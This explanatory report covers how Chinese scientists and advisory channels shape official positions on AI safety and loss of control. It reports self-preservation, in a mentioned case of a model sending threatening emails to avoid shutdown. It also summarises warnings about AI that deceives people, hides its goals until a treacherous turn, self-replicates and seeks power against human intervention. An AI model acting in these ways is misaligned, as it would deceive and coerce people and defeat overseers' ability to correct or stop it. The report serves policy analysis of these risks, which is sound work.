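# How scientific expert opinion influences official Chinese positions on AI safety

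## Who decides and who advises on AI in China

Since about 2020, computer scientists, legal scholars and technical agencies in China have warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do severe harm, and some have warned that people might lose control of it. Similar language now appears in Chinese Communist Party decisions, ministry documents and the speeches of Xi Jinping, who heads both the Party and the state. In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control" (The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026). *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Matt Sheehan, 2024) traces almost the same phrase to an expert committee of the science ministry that published it in September 2021.

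It is hard to establish whether the experts' phrase led to the leader's, because Chinese leaders take most of their advice in private and Party texts don't cite their sources. Any answer has to start with who holds power over AI policy, who advises them, and what both groups mean by the terms they both use.

### The Party and the state

China has a Party hierarchy and a state hierarchy, and the Party outranks the state. The General Secretary, Xi, leads the Party together with the Politburo, a group of about two dozen senior figures with a smaller Standing Committee at its core. The Central Committee, which has roughly two hundred full members, adopts the Party's major decisions at meetings called plenums. The state hierarchy includes the State Council (China's cabinet), the ministries under it, and the National People's Congress (the legislature).

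*Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* explains that Party leaders direct state bodies through reporting lines and through Party committees inside state organisations. Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington, mapped the bureaucracy this way after the US–China summit of May 2026. The reporting lines run to Party commissions, and some government agencies also serve as a commission's office. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet, data and AI content, is also the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi used to chair and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs. The science ministry has had a similar double role since 2023, under a commission led by Ding Xuexiang, another Standing Committee member.

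Six bodies matter most for what follows.

| Body | Work on AI |
|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Writes and enforces most of the binding rules; runs the registration and testing of models |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Advises the leadership on science and funds research; its expert committee issued early ethics principles |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Promotes AI in industry; its agencies set standards and test products |
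| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Represents China in AI diplomacy |
| Ministry of State Security | Intelligence service; takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planner; coordinates AI policy across the ministries |

The State Council issues the major development plans, such as the 2017 plan that set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The legislature has done little so far. It put AI legislation on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft, according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.

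The regulation of recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what users see online, shows how a Party instruction becomes a state rule. In December 2020 the Central Committee called for measures on such algorithms, the first time it had done so in a policy document. The CAC published a draft regulation in August 2021 and, jointly with three other agencies, the final version that December. But Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, found that the CAC had itself pushed its concerns onto the Central Committee's agenda, and that once it had approval it drafted the rules with help from experts attached to other ministries. A policy idea may therefore predate the Party decision that endorses it, and an expert who appears to be following the Party line may have helped an agency to propose it.

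Outsiders hear most often from the foreign ministry, but its statements are rather weak evidence of what domestic regulators will do. The ministry has neither the rank nor the technical staff to direct the agencies that regulate AI at home, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Its statements are good evidence of how China wishes to present itself. In September 2026, for example, when American AI researchers' warnings about human extinction were in the news, ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", as ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported.

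### The experts

Chinese officials need outside help with AI. According to Sheehan's 2023 paper, when CAC staff first met companies to discuss the algorithms they had registered, the staff reportedly showed so little understanding of the technical details that company representatives resorted to metaphors. The foreign ministry relies on think tanks, including an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing. No Chinese agency yet has both the skill to evaluate the most capable models and the authority to act on the results. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap" and finds it in Washington as well.

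The experts who advise on AI hold several kinds of post. Some are academicians, elected members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences or the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which is the country's highest scientific rank. One academician, Zhang Bo, helped set up Tsinghua's AI research group in 1978. University deans often have similar influence. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, returned from the United States to become a dean at Tsinghua and taught many of the founders of China's AI companies. Others run state-backed laboratories. Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Huang Tiejun chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Legal scholars, such as Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, contribute to the debate over regulation.

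Some expert advice comes from technical agencies. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank and testing body under the industry ministry, and its engineers and analysts have worked closely with the CAC. The national computer emergency centre, CNCERT, handles cybersecurity under the CAC. It developed the 2025 edition of China's main AI risk framework with a group of AI institutions, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *New AI Safety Governance Framework Unveiled* (2025). The staff of these agencies are experts but also part of the state, so when a CAICT proposal appears in a regulation, the government has to some extent consulted itself. This differs from outside academics persuading officials.

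One person may also hold several of these roles. Xue Lan, for example, is a Tsinghua dean, chairs the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance and signs international papers on extreme risk. If one of his ideas reaches an official text, it is impossible to tell from his list of posts which one it came through.

Company executives are much less prominent in China than in Washington. Sheehan writes that academics tend to fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies, while business leaders are less eager and less able to shape public debate. Recent history is probably part of the reason. Xi personally decided to cancel the stock market listing of the finance company Ant Group after Jack Ma, the founder of its affiliate Alibaba, criticised the government, and a wider crackdown on technology firms followed. Other executives very likely drew a lesson from this, though that is an inference.

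Companies have influence too, though it is less visible. Tencent, one of China's largest internet firms, popularised the neutral-sounding term "deep synthesis" as a replacement for "deepfakes", and the CAC adopted it in the title of a regulation. Some professors also hold company positions. Zhang Bo, for example, is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products.

Dependence on the state limits what all these people say. Officials choose the members of advisory committees, and public money supports the leading universities and laboratories. According to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay in a newsletter on Chinese AI, experts who understand the system will generally keep quiet about beliefs that conflict with Party guidelines, and a prominent figure may at times repeat a message on instruction. The same essay finds that experts have considerable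 freedom on questions the leadership has not yet settled. Sheehan's 2023 paper likewise describes AI regulation as more open to debate than the status of Taiwan, on which there is almost no room for public discussion. He suggests that this is because AI regulation is technical and new, and no ministry has spent decades defending a position on it.

The date of a statement therefore matters. A scientist who warned about uncontrollable AI in 2021, before the top leadership had taken up the subject, was more likely to be giving his own opinion than one who did so after Xi endorsed human control of AI in October 2023. Silence is harder to interpret because it could reflect indifference or prudence. Logogram considers it unlikely that the warnings are meant to impress foreigners, as some foreign observers suspect, because most of the statements it examined were in Chinese, and many were made in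 speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. It acknowledges that some experts may enjoy placing themselves among the world's far-sighted scientists.

### Safety, security and control

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". Both translations appear on the cover of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the latest edition of the risk framework, with "Safety" in the official English title and "Cybersecurity" in the name of the issuing body, the national cybersecurity standards committee.

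The clearest example of the safety sense is the Central Committee's decision of July 2024, from a meeting known as the Third Plenum. In the official English version, the Party's leaders undertook to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The clause appears in a passage on disaster prevention, food and drug safety and biological hazards, and the decision deals with AI-generated content elsewhere. Sheehan concludes from this placement that the drafters had large-scale dangers to the public in mind, although he found later official commentaries mixed on which dangers those were.

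Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, was plainly writing about security in a September 2026 article. He wrote that hostile forces were using generative AI to spread political rumours at low cost, and called this "a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security", as quoted in China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

Many official statements fall somewhere between the two meanings. Xi's call in 2018 for AI that is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" could describe a system that obeys its operators, but the context pointed towards national security and China's sovereign control of the technology. In an interview with Alex Colville, *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (2024), Sheehan said that the Party had mostly used AI *anquan* to mean ideological and political security, but that over the previous year its usage had moved closer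 to the Western idea of catastrophic risk. But Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes Chinese regulators as still concerned mainly with information security and politically sensitive content. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a commerce ministry spokesperson defended proposed export controls on AI as a way both to "solidify the security baseline" and to keep AI under human control. Readers have to infer the meaning of *anquan* in an official text from its context, which is sometimes not enough to settle it.

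Two kinds of extreme risk recur in these texts. The first is loss of control (失控), in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Since September 2024, Chinese official documents have described this as a future AI acquiring outside resources, copying itself and seeking power. The second is misuse, in which an AI model does what its user wants and helps them design, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

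Official terms also blur this distinction. The 2025 edition of the framework refers to "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, as translated in Carnegie Endowment (2025). According to China Daily, the concern is that models learn the basics of such weapons from their broad training data, which is a misuse risk despite the phrase "loss of control". Guidelines of May 2026 on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, list "operational loss of control" beside software vulnerabilities and corrupted data, which suggests a more ordinary problem than an AI seeking power. Counting how often official texts mention loss of control would combine these different risks.

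### How ideas become policy

Sheehan's 2023 paper has the most developed account of how leaders, officials and experts interact. He started from finished regulations and traced their terms and requirements back to earlier articles, reports and debates. From this he built a model with four layers. The first is events in the world, such as the release of ChatGPT, that create a policy problem. The second is Xi's outlook and Party ideology, which determine how officials understand the problem and which answers they will not consider. The third is what Sheehan calls the "world of ideas", where scholars, scientists, journalists and company lobbyists argue about solutions. The fourth is the Party and state bureaucracy, where competing agencies turn some of the proposals into regulatory text.

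Ideas "pinball" between the layers, in Sheehan's word, rather than passing through them in a fixed order. The recommendation algorithm rules, for example, began with a Party backlash in 2017 against ByteDance's news apps, whose algorithms decided what users read and so weakened the Party's hold on the public agenda. While officials were developing the policy, academics and journalists documented the dangerous conditions that scheduling algorithms created for food delivery workers, and officials added protections for those workers to the regulation. The scholars broadened a rule that the Party already wanted for its own reasons, and this more modest kind of influence may well be more common than putting a new issue on the agenda.

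How much influence experts have also changes over time. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a leadership that has shifted between prioritizing control and growth since 2017, depending on how confident it felt about China's technology and economy. Leaders could therefore be more receptive to the same expert warning in one year than in another.

Sheehan's method has limits, several of which he points out himself. Because it works back from finished regulations, it misses advice that leaders rejected. An earlier article with language matching a regulation does not prove influence, because an official may have commissioned it or its author may have heard privately where policy was heading. Outsiders can also see only part of the bureaucracy. After ChatGPT appeared, the leadership apparently put the National Development and Reform Commission in charge of coordinating AI policy, but it never announced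 this, and Sheehan could not confirm how the arrangement works.

The top level of decision-making is the least visible. When Colville asked what senior leaders understand about AI, Sheehan answered that "we don't really know". He said that "we have to infer" whether Andrew Yao's warnings reach them, with only circumstantial evidence such as a letter of congratulation from Xi to Yao.

This matters more for AI safety than for the rules on which Sheehan based his model. In 2023 he judged that Xi was leaving the details of AI regulation to others, partly on the evidence that state media had not credited Xi with directing it. A year later he told Colville that the Politburo and the Central Committee had begun to want a more direct role because they had come to see AI as a matter of national power. If he is right, decisions on AI safety have moved towards the leaders whose deliberations are hardest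 for outsiders to observe.

Researchers can still study the advice that experts or officials have made public, the wording of the official texts, and what agencies do afterwards. For any official statement on AI risk, they can ask how expert advice could have reached the people responsible for it, how those people wrote and approved the text, and what it obliges anyone to do.

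## What Chinese scientists have warned about, and where they disagree

The Chinese scientists who warn about extreme risks from AI disagree about how soon the danger could arise and what to do about it. Other Chinese experts worry more about unemployment, wasted investment or falling behind the United States. People on each side of these disagreements advise the government.

### The 2021 paper on artificial general intelligence

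The most detailed early warning was *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* ("Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence"), a paper by seven researchers (刘, 张 and colleagues, 2021). It discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a single system that can handle every kind of intelligent task. The seven included Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Gao Wen, who directed a major AI laboratory and, according to Sheehan, sat on several high-level advisory bodies.

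Their argument starts from recursive self-improvement. People can control the first version of an AGI, but the system could then write the rules for its own development far more efficiently than its designers could. Each improvement would speed up the next, until the system was well beyond human understanding.

Gao and his coauthors argue that a system's good behaviour in tests during development would not show that it will be reliable later. A weak system poses little danger because people can control it. Once it surpasses people and has something like human consciousness, nobody can be sure that it will keep obeying. They call this change the "treacherous turn" and compare the problem to that of an employer who delegates work to an agent, except that this agent can devise its own strategies.

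Designers also do not know how to give such a system the right goals. A rule against harming humans leaves "harm" undefined, and it would have to work the first time in situations nobody had foreseen. A system whose goal is to keep people smiling might simply stimulate their facial muscles.

From this they concluded that an "intelligence explosion" leads to catastrophe unless people have set the right conditions beforehand. They gave no probability or date for such an explosion. Their proposed defences included software that monitors an AGI's actions and interrupts unacceptable ones, common safety standards, and methods for giving the system human values.

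Little of this was original. Both the treacherous turn and the list of ways to shape an AI's motives come from *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Logogram also finds the paper confused in places. In one passage "consciousness" is a desirable ability to learn as humans do, and in another it is the reason an AI escapes control. The paper is therefore better evidence that senior Chinese scientists took a foreign argument seriously than that they confirmed it independently.

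Liu and colleagues were in a minority. They complained that Chinese academics and companies paid little attention to AGI safety, and they cited scientists with other views. Zhang Bo, the Tsinghua academician, had written in 2018 that true AI was still far off. The computer scientist Zhou Zhihua had advised against pursuing AGI at all, partly because of the dangers. Huang had replied that nobody could stop the evolution of intelligence.

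The Chinese Academy of Engineering funded the paper through a consulting project on AI security, and the paper ends with recommendations for Chinese policy on AGI. It therefore began as advisory work, but that doesn't mean any official read it.

Gao has since sounded less urgent. At the World AI Conference (WAIC) in July 2024, he described AGI as a distant possibility, according to Sheehan. This is consistent with the 2021 paper, which describes what would follow an intelligence explosion but not when one would occur. However, a distant AGI gives officials much less reason to act soon. Huang's position has shifted too. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, but in 2025 he said the better response to a sharp spear was a stronger shield. Logogram points out that his academy has not produced much safety research.

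### Deception, extinction and the case for stronger rules

In October 2023 four scholars at Chinese institutions joined a much more specific appeal. They were Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zhang Yaqin, all of Tsinghua University, and Gao Qiqi of the East China University of Political Science and Law. Their 21 coauthors included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) argued in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that developers cannot fully specify what they want from an AI system, and that training data never covers every situation the system will meet. A system may therefore pursue goals that nobody intended. If capable enough, it could copy itself across computer networks, acquire money and influence decision-makers to keep people from intervening. The paper adds that people might give up control voluntarily, because companies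 and armies that insisted on checking every AI decision would lose to rivals that did not.

They asked technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Developers of the most capable models would have to make a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that their plans keep risk within acceptable limits. Outside auditors would have access to models from the start of development. Governments would prepare to license exceptionally capable systems and halt their development if dangerous abilities appeared.

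A scholar who signs a joint paper would not necessarily press each of these demands in Beijing, so the signatories' separate statements are better evidence of their own priorities.

Yao's warnings have become more severe. At WAIC 2024 he talked about data security, a fairly conventional problem, as Sun (2024) reported in *Advent of AI Makes Managing Data Security 100 Times Harder*. By June 2025 he was warning that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". MIRI, an American advocacy group, includes the remark in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), its collection of encouraging Chinese statements. Fu (2025) reports in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* that Yao spoke of "existential risks" and gave the example of a model that sent threatening emails to company executives to avoid being shut down.

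The next month he gave a reason that reflects his field, the theory of computation. He said that traditional algorithms come with theoretical guarantees and AI does not. He added that AGI was arriving faster than expected, according to Yicai's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*. In October 2025 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. DigiTimes reported that Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, also signed it.

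Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has been the most direct about extinction. He told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. For the long term, he argued that people had given superintelligence no practical reason to protect them and might need decades to find one. In a 2024 interview, he said a superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants. On a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, he said there was still no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough to rule out catastrophe, and no practical method for doing so.

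Zeng has also worked on proposals closer to government. In November 2025 he co-led a report for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. The report recommended international emergency procedures under which countries could suspend risky experiments and stop the deployment of models. But Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, reported in its newsletter *AI Safety in China #24* that official summaries of the conference's main sessions did not mention AI safety. Concordia AI concluded that experts rather than political leaders were still driving discussion of the subject there.

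Xue Lan, a public policy scholar, focuses more on institutions. MIRI groups him with Yao and Zeng as worried about the deadly potential of superhuman AI, and his signature on the 2023 paper supports that. But in the remark MIRI quotes, from the same April 2026 panel, he complains that international agreements on AI are fragmented and less effective than they should be.

### Research priorities, self-improvement and weapons

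Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is mainly concerned with the balance between safety and capability research. In his first public appearance as director, at WAIC 2024, he called for an urgent shift towards safety. His "AI-45° Law" holds that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. The rule doesn't specify what to do when safety lags. A government could slow the development of more capable models or fund more safety research, and the second is easier to reconcile with China's wish to catch up with the United States.

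A paper setting out this idea sorts safety methods into three layers. The most basic methods train a model to behave roughly as people want, the next let people intervene in how it works, and the most advanced have the model check its own conduct against human values. Logogram judges that this identifies areas of research but is not a detailed plan. Zhou's laboratory also tested 18 leading models in 2025 for signs of dangerous abilities, including self-replication, deception and help with biological weapons.

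Zheng Nanning, an academician and former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, argued at WAIC in July 2025 that AI was already showing some capacity to improve itself. Once it managed its own training, he said, it would develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He added that rushing to deploy AI might give a company or country a temporary advantage but would weaken human oversight.

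This was one slide in a longer talk, and he had not previously spoken in public about the safety of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). It attracted attention because he had lectured to the Politburo that April, but the July speech is not evidence of what he said there.

Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the internet company Baidu, warned about several AI risks in a lecture given in December 2025 and published the following March. He said that the risk of AI helping people to misuse chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials had already risen from "low" to "medium". He also raised concerns about deceptive models, and about AI agents whose interactions could set off unpredictable chains of failures. Yet he expected AGI to take another 15 to 20 years, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

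Zhang and Yao may disagree partly because they define AGI differently. Zhang's definition requires breakthroughs in physical and biological intelligence, including brain-computer links, as well as in software. His estimate points to the early 2040s, close to Huang's long-standing forecast of about 2045. Yao said only that AGI was coming sooner than expected.

They agree more closely about the risk of misuse, which does not depend on AGI. In April 2026, Yao and Zhang attended an International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in London, where participants signed a joint warning about AI-enabled attacks. They wrote that, on current trends, groups with limited technical skill could within a year acquire some cyberattack capabilities that only states now have (Tsinghua AIR, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, 2026).

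### Experts with other priorities

In November 2025, CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, published a report ranking AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology involved. Loss of control scored very high on severity but low on the other two measures, so CAICT gave it only "medium-low" priority and recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Leaks of personal or company data by chatbots received medium priority because they are already likely, though less severe. The report's four authors came from CAICT, an industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

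CAICT and the 2021 paper therefore agree about how bad the outcome would be, but disagree about how much weight to give a severe danger that seems unlikely in the near future. If Yao is right about the pace of progress, CAICT's own method would rank loss of control higher.

CAICT had firmer evidence about cyberattacks, from its tests of 15 Chinese open-source coding models. It found that people without expertise could obtain working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and it rated two of the models high-risk and nine medium-risk. CAICT's report on the tests did not cover chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, although its head, Yu Xiaohui, had warned about AI misuse in those fields at WAIC four months earlier.

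In February 2026, CAICT added loss of control, deception and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, the set of tests it uses to compare models. But Concordia AI found that the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these risks.

Outside the safety debate, many Chinese experts worry about AI's economic effects. Cai Fang, a labour economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues that industrial robots have displaced workers and that the benefits of new technology do not trickle down into jobs. Nie Huihua of Renmin University says that AI benefits business owners but not their employees. Fu also found widespread concern about over-reliance on AI in finance, education and tourism.

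Other scientists think AI is overhyped. Mei Hong, a former president of the China Computer Federation, says that people generalise from isolated successes and promise too much. Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed programme to build AGI, complains that excitement over large language models, the technology behind chatbots, has pushed basic research aside. Scientists who doubt that today's models will lead to AGI have less reason to fear losing control of later ones.

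The fear of falling behind also limits the influence of safety arguments. According to Sheehan, scholars and policy advisers often repeat an established Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. Some in China also see foreign warnings as a form of competition. An essay from Tsinghua University's Centre for International Security and Strategy argues that nobody can prove which AI risk is greatest and that countries now compete to define it. It cites the American emphasis on "existential risks" from "frontier models" as an example.

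### What students thought in 2024

Most students surveyed at China's two leading universities in April 2024 did not share the senior scientists' alarm. China Brief's *Survey* (2024) covered 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University. About 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and only 17.3% thought that it could threaten the human race. When the students ranked possible causes of human extinction, AI with the wrong goals came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics.

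Even so, 85.3% of respondents said the Chinese government should regulate AI, and 60.7% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. A six-month worldwide pause on large AI systems had less support, with 35.2% in favour and 43.3% against.

These figures describe students at two elite universities, not the Chinese public or working AI researchers. The answers were anonymous, but students gave their WeChat account names to receive payment, which may have discouraged politically awkward replies. China Brief acknowledges this problem, particularly for the questions on regulation and cooperation, where the popular answers matched government policy. The survey also predates the Party leadership's July 2024 call for AI safety oversight and most of Yao's starkest warnings, so opinion may have changed since.

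### Which experts hold advisory posts

The experts with formal roles come from more than one camp. The roles listed below are taken from Sheehan, Concordia AI, MIRI and Fu. *国际人工智能安全报告* (2025), the Chinese summary of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment led by Bengio, is the source for Zeng's international role.

| Expert | Main emphasis | Advisory or official role |
|---|---|---|
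| Gao Wen | AGI is dangerous but distant | Several high-level science advisory bodies; has lectured to the Politburo |
| Zheng Nanning | Self-improving AI could exceed human control | Lectured to the Politburo in April 2025 |
| Xue Lan | Extreme risks and weak international rules | Chairs the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance |
| Zhou Bowen | Safety research lags behind capability | Chairs the AI safety working group at the standards committee TC260 |
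| Andrew Yao | Deception and existential risk | Among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes |
| Zeng Yi | Human extinction | Among the leaders of the same association; China's member of the report's government-nominated panel |
| Wei Kai, of CAICT | His institution ranks loss of control medium-low | Vice-chair of Zhou's working group |
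| Pan Helin, economist | Wasteful local investment in new industries | Expert committee under the industry ministry |

There is little evidence about what most Chinese specialists believe about AI safety. The newest survey of experts that Fu could find in November 2025 was from March 2023, before China had its own chatbots. It found mostly negative attitudes towards developing large language models, which is not the same as fear of losing control of them.

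The opinions of the experts whom officials consult matter more for official positions, and these experts disagree. An official who wants to emphasise human control can cite Yao or Zheng, while one who would rather wait can cite CAICT. In either case, the official may already have made the decision and be citing expert opinion only to support it.

The order of events is also easy to get wrong. In July 2025 Xi asked whether every province really needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Pan's warning about local governments blindly backing new industries closely matches that remark, but the press report that Fu cites for the warning appeared in late August, after Xi spoke.

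Scientists' influence would be easier to trace through a distinctive proposal than through a general warning. Almost everyone in this debate can endorse human control of AI, but few people have asked for one-third of research budgets to go to safety. If that figure appeared in a Chinese plan, the case for tracing it to Yao, Xue and their coauthors would be much stronger.

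## Advice given directly to the leadership

Chinese experts can reach the top leaders without first persuading a ministry. They can write a confidential report or a letter, join a study for one of the national academies, submit a proposal as a political adviser, or speak at a meeting that a leader attends. A few lecture to the Politburo. In each case, someone else decides whether the advice goes further, and the expert may never learn why it stopped.

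### Internal reports and written instructions

An internal reference report (*neican*) is a restricted report that an expert or journalist writes for officials. The author usually works at a think tank, a university, a ministry's research institute or the state news agency Xinhua, where editors choose which reports to send up. Private secretaries then help decide which ones a leader sees. A leader who finds a report useful may write a comment on it and forward it to an agency. Officials treat this comment (*pishi*) as an instruction to act.

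The practice spread after China began its economic reforms in the late 1970s. Wang Shaoguang, a political scientist who taught at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, explains in *Formation & functioning of internal reference in six cases* that leaders had relied on a small circle of advisers but needed much wider expertise to run a modern economy. He writes that leaders now mark, comment on and forward such reports almost daily. The leadership also keeps a list of "Directly Managed Experts", whose advice counts for more than that of other researchers.

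A written instruction from a senior official gives a proposal that official's approval and makes it more likely to advance, according to *Written Comment*, an entry in China Media Project's glossary of Chinese political language. Some universities and think tanks value an instruction from a provincial leader or above as highly as an article in a leading journal. This gives researchers a career reason to submit reports that a leader would like to endorse, and probably discourages unwelcome warnings. *The CCP's Neican/Pishi Model* (Tsai, 2015) calls the combination of report and instruction "a unique pattern of policy-making".

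Advice given directly to the leadership can quickly become policy. In 1987 Wang Jian, a researcher at the state planning commission, used Xinhua's internal channel to propose that China's coastal regions import materials on a large scale, process them and export the products. In January 1988 Deng Xiaoping, then China's most powerful leader, called for bold action on the coast. The Politburo approved a coastal strategy on 6 February, and on 18 March the State Council extended the open economic zones to 140 cities and counties.

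A report can also fail at any stage. The editors may reject it, a secretary may set it aside, or the leader may read it without writing an instruction. Even if the leader writes one, an agency may do only the minimum required. Outsiders rarely see any of this. An early study by Schoenhals found that *Neibu Cankao*, a restricted news bulletin for the elite, remained almost inaccessible to foreigners even as other supposedly classified publications became easier to obtain.

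The cases that become public are therefore mostly successes. All six in Wang Shaoguang's account changed policy. One was a 1993 internal report on the capacity of the Chinese state, which he wrote with the economist Hu Angang. By his count, six of its seven recommendations later became policy. He was well placed to know, but he was also assessing his own influence. His cases show that internal reports can influence policy, but they don't show how often this happens.

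No internal report on loss of control is publicly known to have drawn a comment from a top leader. This is only weak evidence that no such report exists, because the system is designed to keep these documents secret.

### The 1986 letter and the 863 Program

A few eminent scientists have bypassed the editors and written directly to the leadership. On 3 March 1986, Wang Ganchang, Wang Daheng, Chen Fangyun and Yang Jiachi, all members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sent the Central Committee a proposal on high technology. They urged China to keep up with the most strategic technologies being developed abroad and to build its own high-tech sector faster.

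Wang Shaoguang does not explain how the letter reached Deng. Chinese accounts generally report that Zhang Hong, Deng's son-in-law and an official at the Academy of Sciences, delivered it. They date Deng's reply to 5 March, two days after the letter. He gave a written instruction to decide the matter quickly and without delay.

The instruction left open what China would fund. Over the next six months, the Central Committee and the State Council had more than 200 experts draw up a strategy. Their strategy went through three rounds of scientific and technical assessment before the leadership approved the National High-Tech R&D Program. Its usual name, the 863 Program, comes from the year and month of the letter.

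Several things probably helped the proposal win approval. The scientists had worked on China's first atomic bomb or its early satellites, so leaders had already trusted them with the country's most sensitive projects. Their letter bypassed the usual filters through a family connection. The proposal also served one of Deng's existing aims, and it was easy to approve in principle because it left the cost and the choice of technologies for later.

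In another letter, written in February 1984, a group of 32 scientists proposed a Chinese research station in Antarctica, with a budget of 110 million yuan over ten years. Five senior figures, including the premier, Zhao Ziyang, wrote comments on the letter. Leaders hesitated because the project offered no immediate economic return, but they approved the station on a compromise budget, and it opened in February 1985.

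Andrew Yao or Zheng Nanning might have enough standing to write such a letter about AI. But both of these letters were requests for the state to build something. A scientist who warns about loss of control may be asking leaders to restrain a technology they want, and if the restraint works, there is no visible achievement to point to. Zhou Bowen's call for more safety research is closer to the 1986 letter than is the pause on superintelligence that Yao endorsed, so on this precedent it would have the better chance of success.

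### Academy studies, political advisers and symposia

The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Engineering also advise the government as institutions. A ministry may commission a study, or academicians may propose one. The academy appoints a working group, reviews its draft and sends the finished report to the government. Review by fellow academicians gives the report more authority than one person's letter, but it takes time and may tone down warnings that only a minority supports.

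Gao Wen's 2021 paper, which warned of extreme AI risk, came out of an Academy of Engineering project that advised the government. It is not publicly known whether that advice included the paper's warnings.

Scientists can also make proposals as members of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), a national advisory body that meets every March. The conference's staff decide whether to accept each proposal and which ministry should answer it. The ministry has to reply but does not have to agree. It receives many proposals each year, and it may be the body whose policy the member wants to change. A proposal can put a subject on record but seldom forces a decision by itself.

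Wang Shaoguang describes a related route, a proposal to the national legislature, which took much more work than advising the leadership directly. In May 1984 Cao Siyuan, a researcher at a government institute, persuaded a delegate to submit his draft proposal for a bankruptcy law. A State Council research centre held six seminars on it with the ministries, where Cao argued his case. He joined the official drafting group the following January. When the legislature's Standing Committee first discussed the draft in the summer of 1986, 41 of the 50 speakers opposed it. Cao sent every member his book on the subject and telephoned each of them. The law passed that December by 101 votes to none, with nine abstentions.

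Symposia let experts argue with each other, and sometimes with officials, before a decision. The organisers choose the participants, who may therefore hold views that officials already favour. At a conference of young economists at Moganshan in September 1984, one group wanted the state to adjust prices gradually and another wanted to free them. During the debate, Hua Sheng and others suggested combining the two. The idea still needed an official who could take it to the leadership, and Hua presented it afterwards to Zhang Jinfu, secretary-general of the Party's leading group on the economy. In March 1985 the State Council freed the prices of industrial inputs outside the state plan.

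One such meeting about AI with a Politburo member is on record. Shortly before the World AI Conference in July 2025, Geoffrey Hinton and Yao met Chen Jining, who heads the Party in Shanghai. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Microsoft adviser Craig Mundie joined them. In a separate meeting, Hinton told Long Teng, a vice minister of science, that AI must remain under human control. Concordia AI thinks it likely that Hinton raised loss of control at both meetings, but the official accounts do not specify which risks they discussed and give no sign that either official changed his mind.

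### How the Politburo's study sessions work

The most prominent advice on AI comes in collective study sessions, at which the Politburo hears a lecture, discusses it and then listens to a speech by the General Secretary. The first such lecture was in 1986, when the justice minister invited the legal scholar Sun Guohua to teach central leaders about law, according to the Zhengzhou Evening News (2014). The sessions became regular in December 2002 under Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor. *CCP Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (Gore, 2020) attributes them partly to officials' urgent need for new knowledge during rapid technological change.

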